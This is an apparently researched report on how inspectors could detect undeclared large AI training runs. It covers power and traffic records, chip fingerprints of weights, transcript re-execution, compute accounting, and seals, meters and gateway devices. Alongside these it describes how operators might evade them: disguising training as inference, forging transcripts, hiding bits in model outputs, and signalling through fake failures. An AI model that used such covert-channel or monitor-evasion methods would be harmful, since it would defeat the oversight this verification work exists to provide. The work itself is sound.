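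Inspectors can also use records of outside traffic to check a claim that a site spent the past month serving customers. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, 16,000 GPUs answering text requests would exchange about 27 TB a day with the outside world. If a telecommunications company recorded much less, the developer would need to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, since a developer can also run models for its own research without sending the results anywhere.

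### Heat and electricity

The cooling system's logs show how much heat the hall produced, and the building's power meters show how much electricity it used. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s would take 18 days, and at 700 watts per chip, the GPUs alone would use up to 4.9 gigawatt-hours. The operator controls the building's records, but the electricity company has a separate meter and usually keeps the readings for years because it uses them for billing.

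The operator's records wouldn't reveal much about the moment the run stopped. Commercial electricity meters often record only an average every 15 minutes, so a quick switch from training to serving customers' requests might barely show. The records are more useful for checking the operator's account of the previous weeks, such as a scheduler log that lists half the chips as idle.

An operator with its own generators could use some electricity that that meter doesn't record. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and check whether the cooling equipment matches the reported electricity use.

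### Who can alter the evidence

Most of the evidence is in the operator's hands.

| Trace | How long it can last | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Until other work overwrites it or the power goes off | Operator | Fragments of a model or its data |
| Local drives | Until the operator deletes or overwrites the data | Operator | Pieces of a checkpoint |
| Shared storage | Until the operator deletes the data | Operator | The model's size and progress |
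| Scheduler and network logs | Months, if the operator keeps them | Operator | Which chips worked together, and when |
| Saved usage readings | Months, if the operator keeps them | Operator | How busy the chips were |
| GPU error counts | Up to the life of the chip | Operator | Hardware faults |
| Management controllers | Until the log fills up or an administrator clears it | Operator | Restarts and faults |
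| Cooling and building power records | Months, if the operator keeps them | Operator | Heat and electricity use |
| Carriers' traffic records | Depends on the company | Telecommunications companies | Data entering and leaving the site |
| Electricity company's meter | Usually years | Electricity company | Total electricity use |
| Repair and delivery records | Usually years | Suppliers and contractors | Replaced parts and new equipment |
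| Memories | Years | Staff and contractors | What the run was for and who ordered it |

Repair records may show that a site was busy, but not whether it was training a model. Faulty GPUs stopped Meta's Llama 3 run 148 times in 54 days, so a long run on a similar scale would probably generate many orders for replacement parts. But serving customers also wears out chips, so it would generate orders too.

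Outside companies are less independent when the violator is a government, which may own the electricity company or be able to order a supplier to change its records. To falsify these records, the government would have to involve more people in the deception and make records from several organizations agree.

### Recognizing training from power use

Electricity records show that chips were busy, but the work may have been permitted. More detailed measurements can distinguish training from inference. In a training step, the chips run the model on some data, work backward to find out how to change the weights, and update them. Inference only requires running the model. The weight update mostly moves data and involves little arithmetic, so the power draw dips briefly during it.

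Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of an H200, a recent NVIDIA GPU. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, then trained a program to classify the samples and tested it on models left out of its training data. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. The hardest to detect was a light form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) mixed in with inference. The program often failed to detect it until they added a rule to check for the dip.

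Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used no extra sensors. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including temperature, memory use and power. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier and the disguises in turn. An operator who controls the software could falsify the readings, but they assume that future hardware will prevent this.

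Kimpson (2026) reversed the method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a system that learned what permitted work looked like on an H200 and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of training. The median delay before an alarm was three seconds. But an operator could defeat the check by secretly training while inspectors recorded the permitted work. In one test, adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work hid a run completely, with no sign that anything was wrong.

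Kimpson and colleagues searched simulated data on a building's power use for the repeating pattern of training. The chips use more power while computing and less while exchanging results, and in the simulation this cycle repeated about once a second.

| Study | Measurement | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one GPU | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
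| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Current to one GPU | Detected all 188 hidden episodes of training | Flagged at least 99.9% of samples |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole facility | Detected at least 96% of undisguised runs | Detected at least 87% of runs within a day |

These results are encouraging, but the tests were far easier than a real inspection. Both studies with current sensors used a single H200 at the engineering company Amodo Design, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson's system also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. At that rate, 16,000 GPUs would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the results from many chips.

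The facility study's detector searched for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds, whereas a normal training step on Meta's 98,000-GPU cluster took about 20 seconds. The method might therefore need changes to work on the largest runs. It also detects non-training loads with a similar rhythm. However, in small experiments, the most effective disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to train a model equally well.

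All four methods need data from before the run stopped. A team that arrives six hours later with a current sensor will measure only the current used to serve the customers' requests. The electricity company's readings are far too infrequent, because the facility method needs at least two a second. Inspectors would need to have installed meters in advance.

### How much training?

Even correctly classifying a workload as training doesn't show that the training was forbidden. A developer may be allowed to fine-tune existing models, train small ones or carry out a large run it has declared. Baker and colleagues therefore treat workload classification as a supplement to more detailed checks.

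Power readings might seem to offer a way to measure the size of a run, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on A100 GPUs. They model power as

P = r × F + P₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy used per operation, and P₀ covers everything else, such as cooling. An inspector with a meter knows only *P*. The operator can change *r* considerably, for example by using less precise numbers. It can then run the declared work efficiently and spend the energy it saves on hidden work.

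In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. In an actual test, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity. The researchers lowered the limit on hidden work to 5.9 percent by assuming that inspectors had much more information and could rerun the declared work. At a site with 98,000 chips, 5.9 percent is the capacity of nearly 5,800 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 50 days.

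The meter can therefore help show that a site was busy, and one that takes readings often enough may show that the site was training a model. To establish the size of the run, inspectors need a checkpoint, reliable job records or testimony from someone who worked on it.

### Proving that memory is empty

Some verification proposals would have operators wipe their servers regularly and prove that nothing remained, so that hidden training could not build up results over time. Amodo Design tested how long this might take:

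1. The inspector sends the server a random starting number.
2. The server uses it to calculate enough data to fill all of its memory and drives.
3. The inspector asks for data from randomly chosen locations and sets a time limit too short for the server to calculate the answers again.

If the answers are correct and on time, the server must have stored the data, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

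The company's result has become known as a 24-hour wipe of a rack, but nobody wiped a rack. As samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, explains, the engineers filled one 1 TB drive, which slowed down sharply after the first 12 GB or so and took 95 minutes. They scaled this up to an NVIDIA GB200 system with 15 TB of storage:

15 × 95 minutes = 1,425 minutes, or about 24 hours

Faster drives, or writing to several at once, could shorten this time. Based on tests with H200s, samdorey estimates 43 minutes for one GB200 server without the drives.

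Estimates of how much data would be left after a wipe also differ. samdorey expects it to be less than about 1 GB. One reading of the results gives over 100 TB for a full rack, because it counts spare storage inside the drives that the server can't normally reach.

None of these figures shows that traces of a paused run survive for a day. Proving that memory is empty is much harder than making particular data unreadable. The proof has to cover all the memory at once, because an operator could otherwise move data between drives during the test. An operator hiding a run only has to make the checkpoint and the relevant logs unreadable, without proving that it has done so. The test also didn't examine whether inspectors could recover part of a deleted checkpoint from the spare storage.

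### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who know about a training run still know about it after it is paused. Public credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues, and probably leave out many people who built or maintained the data centers. At a known site, the people who know something about an undeclared run could include the engineers, the officials who ordered it, the staff who manage the chips and anyone who helped deceive the inspectors.

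Baker and colleagues propose sending relevant employees to regular private meetings in a building that the inspectors control. If everyone goes and every meeting lasts equally long, the employer can't tell who has reported something. An employee who doesn't know about the violation could still notice an error in the operator's declaration. For example, an engineer could point out that a list of jobs includes one their team never ran. The rules could limit the questions so that inspectors don't learn unrelated secrets.

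Governments could also offer asylum or money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the claim independently.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a government could restrict the secret to a few loyal people and keep them under surveillance. It could also divide the work so that few of them understood its purpose. If AI systems took over engineering work, fewer people would need to know.

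Interviews are much more likely to expose a run when many employees know about it. Suppose a developer has 300 employees and inspectors interview 20 of them at random. If 30 employees know about the run, the chance of interviewing at least one of them is 89 percent. If only five know, it is 29 percent. Employees who know may also lie convincingly. If each has a 10 percent chance of revealing the run when interviewed, the chance that inspectors learn of it is 18 percent when 30 employees know and 3 percent when five do.

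Moving the run to a smaller site could reduce the number of witnesses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less public attention. Satellites may also miss sites below 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. But the operator would need people at both sites to move the run, and some of them might not otherwise have known about it.

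### What would support a finding

The strongest case would combine a checkpoint above the limit with records that place the training at the site. Inspectors could use the scheduler log to identify the chips that ran the job, and the electricity company's meter readings to confirm that the site used enough power during those weeks. An engineer could explain what the job was. If the operator had moved the run, inspectors would also want evidence of the transfer and job records from the second site. Power use there might not have risen much if the run had replaced other work.

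Without a checkpoint, inspectors need evidence from sources that the operator doesn't control. Suppose they start with a 10 percent suspicion. They find that electricity use and outside traffic contradict the operator's account, which would happen 60 percent of the time with a guilty operator and 10 percent with an innocent one. The probability of guilt rises to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.40

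Then an engineer independently describes a forbidden run. If that would happen 20 percent of the time with a guilty operator and 1 percent with an innocent one, the probability becomes

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.93

A second log from the same operator would add much less, because whoever falsified the first could have falsified the second too. Even at 93 percent, the inspectors might not know whether the run had passed the limit. They could report strong evidence of undeclared training and demand the checkpoint. If the agreement required the operator to keep it, failing to produce it would be a violation in itself.

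## Inspecting chips for records of past training

Once a training run is paused, inspectors depend mostly on logs and checkpoints that the operator can alter or delete. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips keep their own records. Inspectors would read what a chip had done over the past few months, so stopping a run before they arrived would no longer hide it.

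The design has three parts:

1. **On the chip.** Firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. **At the data center.** The operator keeps a training transcript for each run and has to explain every fingerprint with it.
3. **In the supply chain.** Governments track chips from the factory, so inspectors have a complete list to choose from.

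The chip registry could start at the factories, since fewer than two dozen could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. If any chips went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible for them.

### Fingerprints of the weights

In a large run, each chip usually holds part of the model's weights, and training changes them at every step. The firmware would freeze the chip at random moments, copy its weights to the operator's storage and calculate a hash of the copy. This hash, which serves as the fingerprint, would stay on the chip in memory that only the firmware can write to, or go to a server that the inspectorate trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each save.

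In Shavit's example, each chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average. A cluster of 10,000 chips would therefore save 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds. In synchronous training, the other chips have to wait while one is frozen to save its fingerprint. If each freeze took a second, the run would lose about 1.2 percent of its time. A run on 98,000 chips would lose 11 percent, so the firmware on very large clusters would have to save less often or faster.

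An inspector would check a chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The inspector could do this at the data center, or the operator could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site, which would keep foreign inspectors out of the building.

### How many chips to inspect

As with the servers in a challenge inspection, inspectors can check a random sample. If a share *f* of the chips took part in a run, the chance that *n* random chips include at least one of them is

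1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP lasting 29 days. Then *f* is 1 percent, and for 300 chips the chance is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

The chip must also have saved a fingerprint during the run. At one every ten days on average, the chance of at least one in 29 days is 1 − e^(−2.9), or 94.5 percent. The chance of finding a fingerprint among 300 chips is therefore

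1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.945)³⁰⁰ = 0.94

A fingerprint from the third day of a run shows only that a small run was under way, so Shavit counts only fingerprints from the second half. Inspectors would then need to check about 390 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding one, and they would have to investigate any run that had passed half the limit.

The fingerprints stay on the chip after the run ends, so the frequency of inspections mainly determines how soon inspectors discover the run. With monthly inspections, they would find the 29-day run within about a month of its end. To find it sooner, they would have to inspect several times within the 29 days. Even that would be too slow against a violator with 100,000 chips, who could finish in three days. Inspectors would almost certainly find the evidence, because a tenth of the country's chips took part, but only after the model had been trained.

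A violator might instead use 1,000 chips for 290 days. Only 0.1 percent of the chips would then take part, but inspectors would have about ten monthly chances to find one. If they checked 300 chips each month, the chance of choosing at least one participant would be

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

Slowing a training run does little to help a violator avoid detection. Shavit found that extending a run to as much as 100 times its original duration lowered the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

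Small runs are much harder to find. The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, a 2020 language model) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

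Shavit also estimated the staff needed to watch for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check 232,000 of them a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number needed grows with the world's supply of chips, so the estimate could soon be too low.

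An operator might be able to evade this sampling by withholding a few chips. In the first example, only about three of the 300 selected chips would have taken part in the run, and the operator would know which ones. It could plausibly claim that those chips had failed and that it had scrapped them. An agreement could require operators to keep broken chips until inspectors had examined them, and could treat a missing chip as a violation.

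### Training transcripts and re-execution

A fingerprint alone doesn't show how large a run was or whether the agreement allowed it, so the operator has to match it to a transcript containing the training code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors could then calculate the run's total computation.

Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would cost as much as the original. Shavit instead adapts a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021, in which the checker repeats only selected segments:

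1. The operator files hashes of the transcript before learning which parts inspectors will check, much like a mailbox declaration at an enrichment plant.
2. Inspectors choose several pairs of neighboring checkpoints.
3. The operator loads the first checkpoint of each pair, with the data that followed it, into a "trusted cluster". This is a small group of chips that both sides have checked and cut off from outside networks.
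4. The cluster repeats the training and compares the result with the second checkpoint and with any fingerprint from that segment.
5. The cluster reports only whether the transcript passed.

The inspectors never see the weights, data or code. Repeating 1 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about 70,000 chip-hours, or three days on 1,000 chips.

Jia and colleagues designed their method for disputes over who owns a model, where the cheater never trained it. A government hiding a training run has the real training transcript to work from, and might spend more on forging a false one than it spent on the training.

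### False transcripts

Baker and colleagues and Shavit describe several ways to construct a false transcript, along with possible countermeasures.

| False account | Countermeasure | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One long run appears as many short ones | Every run must start from random weights that inspectors can generate again | Developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model |
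| Segments of different runs appear as one run | Test every segment for sudden jumps in the weights | Repeating a few random segments would probably miss the join |
| The operator arranges the data to produce weights it chose beforehand | The data must be in a verifiably random order | In reinforcement learning, the model generates data as it trains |
| The "training" code copies finished weights hidden in the data | Check that the code has the structure of ordinary training | A well-disguised program might pass |

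The second row shows the limits of random checks. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and only one contains a join, repeating ten random segments gives a 1 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors therefore need tests that take little enough compute to run on all 1,000.

One such test, by Choi and colleagues, relies on a model temporarily remembering its most recent training data better than older data. Inspectors can check whether each checkpoint remembers the data that the transcript lists just before it. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that this test doesn't reliably detect training data that the operator left out of the transcript.

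Shavit pointed out that inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing them. If the inspectorate stored the transcripts securely, it could also apply better tests years later. But Shavit acknowledged that no known method was provably secure against a well-funded state and that finding one might take a long time.

### Getting the same numbers twice

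Even an honest transcript may not produce exactly the same weights when inspectors repeat the training. Chips round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with 16-bit numbers:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the chip can't represent −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ slightly, and these differences can grow over a run. If inspectors accept an approximate match, a violator can hide some changes.

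In 2026, Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add, then reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training. However, an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating a chip this way is about 10,000 times slower, so it would suit spot checks of single operations better than repeating whole segments.

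*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) studied inference on NVIDIA GPUs. Repeated calculations matched exactly when the chip model, software, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same, except in a few programs that added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Inspectors could demand an exact match if the operator also recorded how many requests the chip was handling together, which is only one extra number per calculation. The experiments didn't cover training, which also involves calculating gradients and combining them across thousands of chips.

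Liu and Sharma did test their system on training. It records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, along with a hash of the data. The fingerprint at the end of one step has to match the one at the start of the next, so an operator can't easily insert undeclared training between them. The system also repeats about 1 percent of the steps. If 300 steps are false, the chance that it repeats at least one of them is 95 percent, by the same formula as for chips.

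Liu and Sharma designed their method to make published research more trustworthy. It added at most 19 percent to the training time and 11 percent to the memory use of a model with 2 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it works for models hundreds of times larger. It also relies on a checking program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or alter this program, which would be a risky assumption about a government.

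Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a trusted cluster because they let an operator prove a calculation is correct without revealing the inputs. But *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and difficult to use for routine training of large models.

### Compute accounting

A genuine transcript of one run doesn't rule out a second, undeclared run on the same chips. Baker and colleagues address this with compute accounting, in which an operator's declared work must account for nearly everything its chips did. Inspectors would re-run declared work to confirm that it was real, and use meters to count the hours when the chips were active.

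They would then estimate how many of those hours the declared work needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a program achieves. It ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, so an estimate of the chip-hours a training run needs depends heavily on the figure used. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization and 5.6 million at 50 percent.

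If inspectors assumed 50 percent efficiency, an honest operator that reached only 40 percent would have 1.4 million chip-hours it couldn't explain. If they accepted 40 percent, an operator that secretly reached 50 could hide the same amount. Over four declared runs, it could hide enough chip time for a fifth run of the same size. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on similar clusters and helping honest operators become more efficient, perhaps with compensation.

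They describe two other ways to do the accounting. One estimates the number of operations from power use, but an operator can change how much energy each operation takes. The other compares the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. The two approaches based on chip-hours can work together, because a program that ran more efficiently than declared might also have a different power pattern.

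An operator could also exaggerate its lawful work by reporting the same job twice or by adding useless calculations to the declared code without running them. Inspectors can search for duplicates fairly easily, but Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations to be harder to detect.

### A run paused ten times

Suppose a site uses all of its 10,000 chips for an undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator pauses the run for ten one-day inspections, so it takes 39 days instead of 29. The pauses divide the training into 11 pieces of about 2.6 days each.

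If inspectors check ten random chips at the first visit, their chance of finding at least one fingerprint is

1 − e^(−10 × 2.6 / 10) = 0.93

That fingerprint wouldn't prove a violation, because the run would have completed only an eleventh of its computation. But the operator would have to explain it in a way that fit the fingerprints inspectors found on later visits.

The operator might describe the 11 pieces as separate runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, each far below the limit. But only the first would start from random weights, and each of the others would start from the previous run's final weights. If the agreement counted earlier training toward a model's total, inspectors could add the pieces together and get 10²⁵ FLOP.

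Under compute accounting, the operator would also have to explain how its chips were used. Over 39 days, the site has 9.4 million chip-hours available, of which 2.4 million fall during the inspections. If the chips were idle at those times, the operator would have to explain why they stopped for every visit. It could avoid this by serving customers during the visits, but it would still have to account for the other 7 million chip-hours, and pausing more often wouldn't reduce that number.

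Moving the run wouldn't reduce it either, because the chips at the second site would also save fingerprints and use chip-hours. To hide the run, the operator would need chips missing from the inspectors' list, or a false account of lawful work that would pass re-execution.

### Chips that inspectors can't trust

Nobody has built the whole system, and the firmware is probably the hardest part. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments might be unable to upgrade or even find these chips. As long as the chips remain useful, they limit how small a run inspectors can reliably detect. Replacing them would be expensive. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues use, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

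New chips would also need protection against tampering by their owners. An owner could install an older version of the firmware that saved no fingerprints, then update it just before an inspection. The chip would therefore have to reject old versions and prove that approved firmware had been running all along. Baker and colleagues suggest electronic checks at random times, or a counter that goes up whenever a chip runs without approved firmware.

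Shavit accepted that a state with unlimited access to a chip could defeat the chip's security, but expected most such attacks to leave physical damage that inspectors could find. Baker and colleagues are less confident. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. A software attack might leave no physical damage. If the flaw was in the hardware itself, the manufacturer might have to replace the chips.

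Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about logging weights on chips. In 2025 they rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that it was one to five years away. They also thought it was probably worth trying on existing chips, even though those are less secure. Baker and colleagues see separate monitoring devices as the better option for older chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such device, a network tap, for checking declared work.

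Shavit's design also exempts some chips from monitoring. Scientists use AI chips for work such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would have to be exempt until researchers solved that problem. In a country with a million chips, exempting 1 percent would leave 10,000 unmonitored, enough to complete the 29-day run without saving any fingerprints.

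## Seals, cameras and meters that keep watch between visits

Many existing chips can't keep trustworthy records, so an inspectorate could leave its own devices around them between visits. Nuclear inspectors have used seals this way since the 1960s and later added cameras and sensors. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and received data remotely from 165 facilities.

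### How a nuclear seal works

A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, door or valve, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes the traditional metal seal, which is no larger than a coin:

1. An inspector passes a wire around the item so that nobody can open it without cutting the wire.
2. The inspector threads the wire through a metal base and snaps on a cap. Both parts have unique markings on the inside.
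3. On a later visit, sometimes years afterward, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna.
4. Staff there compare the markings with earlier images to make sure the seal isn't a counterfeit.

If the item still needs watching, the inspector attaches a new seal before leaving. The IAEA is gradually replacing the metal seals with a type that inspectors can check on site. They photograph the seal when they attach it and compare those pictures with new ones on the next visit. The IAEA says the camera's software also records who attached the seal, where and when.

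Other seals are electronic. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes one that sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fiber about eight times a second and records the time and length of every opening. If someone breaks into its housing, the seal erases the secret keys that protect its data. Plant staff can attach this seal themselves, as long as an inspector checks it before anyone removes it.

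An intact seal proves little if someone has cut through the back of the container. Inspectors therefore examine the container too, and can scan its surface with a laser to check whether anyone has cut it open and welded it shut.

### Cameras, sensors and missing data

IAEA cameras take still pictures, which use less battery power than video and are easier to review. Software picks out the pictures that show movement, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2016). Other instruments measure radiation, temperature or the flow of a liquid without an inspector present.

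Each device has to show that its data is genuine. It can use a secret key to calculate a code from each picture or reading and send the code with the data. If someone changes the data, the code no longer matches. The device also encrypts the data so that outsiders can't read it. The IAEA protects its cameras with three layers of cryptography and with housings that reveal tampering.

The IAEA also checks every night whether its remotely connected equipment is working. If a device fails, technicians can often diagnose the fault from Vienna. The IAEA sometimes uses two devices together, so that one failure doesn't force inspectors to measure the nuclear material again. It treats evidence of tampering as a possible anomaly, which may point to a violation.

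The IAEA's cameras, monitoring instruments and electronic seals rarely fail. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts their availability above 99.9 percent. In Ukraine, these devices kept monitoring nuclear material at sites that inspectors had trouble reaching.

Seals, cameras and meters work only while the host leaves them in place. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from equipment it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The cameras kept recording until June 2022, when Iran removed 27 of them. The IAEA could no longer track how many centrifuge parts Iran was making, and cameras it installed later could not show what it had missed.

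Such a gap would be especially serious at a data center, because inspectors can't go back and measure past computation. If a seal on a uranium cask fails, they can still open the cask and measure what is inside. A large training run can finish in a month, so an inspectorate that lost the use of its monitoring devices would have to respond within days.

### Devices for a data center

| Device | Where it sits | What it measures | What a pause would look like |
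|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | On the cables supplying the site or a hall | Electricity use | Power falls, or the rhythm of training disappears |
| Rack seal | On doors, panels and cable connections | Openings | No change |
| Network tap | On every cable between the cluster and the outside world | The data passing through | Little change, unless the run moves or customers' work replaces it |
| Link monitor or limiter | Between groups of servers | The amount of data they exchange | Heavy, regular traffic stops |

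A power meter is the simplest of these. Earlier tests suggest that it needs at least two readings a second to detect the rhythm of training. At 4 bytes per reading, a month of data is about 21 megabytes, which is easy to store and send. Over several inspections, the data could show whether power use changed each time inspectors gave notice.

The inspectorate would have to trust that nobody had altered the meter and that all the electricity passed through it. Equipment that smooths a data center's power use could also hide the rhythm of training, so the meter might need to sit between that equipment and the chips. The operator has less to worry about, because a sensor clamped around a power cable has no connection to the computers, though it could still reveal how busy the site is and perhaps how long each training step takes.

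Rack seals would be harder to live with. A site with 98,000 GPUs, at 72 to a rack, has about 1,360 racks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on the Llama 3 run. At this site, that would mean

98,000 × 24 / 50,000 = 47 failures a day

Technicians could fix some failures by restarting a machine, but they would still have to open racks every day, and inspectors couldn't travel to the site for each repair. Electronic seals would suit this work better than metal ones, because technicians could open a rack, replace the part and close the seal again. Inspectors would later compare the recorded openings with the repair log and camera images. The parties could also leave the racks unsealed and monitor only the doors of the hall, but then they would learn less about what technicians did inside.

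### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A network tap could record all the data crossing a cluster's boundary without showing it to the inspectorate. The fingerprinting paper proposes a gateway through which all of this data would have to pass:

1. **Preparing random numbers.** The operator and the inspectorate each choose a number and commit to it before seeing the other's. The gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
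2. **Cleaning the packets.** Data travels in packets, whose address labels contain fields that an operator could use for secret messages. The gateway overwrites those fields with the shared random numbers or with zeros.
3. **Fixing the timing.** The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between them could also carry a message.
4. **Hashing.** A processor calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate.
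5. **Checking the hashes.** A glass component splits the light in the outgoing fiber, giving the operator a copy of everything the inspectorate receives. The operator can recalculate the hashes to confirm that they contain no other information.
6. **Keeping the data.** The operator stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
7. **Auditing a sample.** Inspectors choose some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to an isolated facility, which re-executes the work and reports whether it was what the operator declared.

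Each side relies on its own equipment and watches the other's through the splitters, which are simple enough for both to inspect. The two sides therefore don't have to trust the same processor, which matters because nobody can reliably prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw.

The operator may need a lot of storage. Chatbots usually send each token as soon as the model produces it, with about 200 bytes of packaging. If 16,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the site would send

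16,000 × 2,000 × 200 × 86,400 = 5.5 × 10¹⁴ bytes a day

or 550 TB. Keeping this for 30 days would take about 1,100 drives of 15 TB each. The paper nevertheless expects storage to be a negligible share of a data center's cost.

The gateway makes the results of forbidden training harder to remove from the cluster, but it doesn't detect or prevent the training itself. A violator could pause a run without leaving a trace in the hashes, but sending a 14 TB checkpoint to another site would create hashes that the violator would later have to explain. Serving customers with an undeclared model would also be risky, because the answers wouldn't match when inspectors re-ran the requests on the declared one.

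An operator could still hide information in the answers themselves. When a model chooses among several likely words, small differences in calculation can change the choice, and inspectors have to tolerate some of this. The paper estimates that an operator could exploit the tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits per token. On 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

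At this rate, the operator could move a 1 TB model out in 2.3 days and a 14 TB checkpoint in about a month. These are worst cases, in which the operator controls every answer and the site runs at full capacity. Exact re-execution would largely prevent such transfers, and recent work on inference suggests that it is possible.

An operator could send much less data through fake hardware failures. Each one could encode about 13 bits in the timing of when an answer breaks off. At 96 failures a day, the normal number for 200,000 GPUs, the operator could send only about 1,250 bits a day. More failures than that would attract attention.

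The design fails if data can leave by another route, such as a hidden radio, signals on the power lines or a drive in someone's pocket, so the inspectorate would also have to guard or monitor the building.

### Slowing the links between servers

During inference, a small group of chips works closely together to answer a request, but it doesn't need to exchange data with other groups. In a large training run, the groups also have to share their updates to the model. An agreement could therefore allow fast links within each group and only slow links between groups.

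Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. They trained two language models and ran three kinds of inference: answering text requests, generating images and generating short videos.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Answering text requests | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Generating images | Up to 700 kilobytes per second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
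| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed limiting data transfer to 1 megabyte per second. All three kinds of inference stayed below that limit once the model was loaded, and both kinds of training exceeded it. Loading is a problem because a 70-billion-parameter model is about 140 GB and would take 39 hours to load at that speed. They suggest allowing occasional bursts above the limit, or sending each model through a server that the inspectorate trusts.

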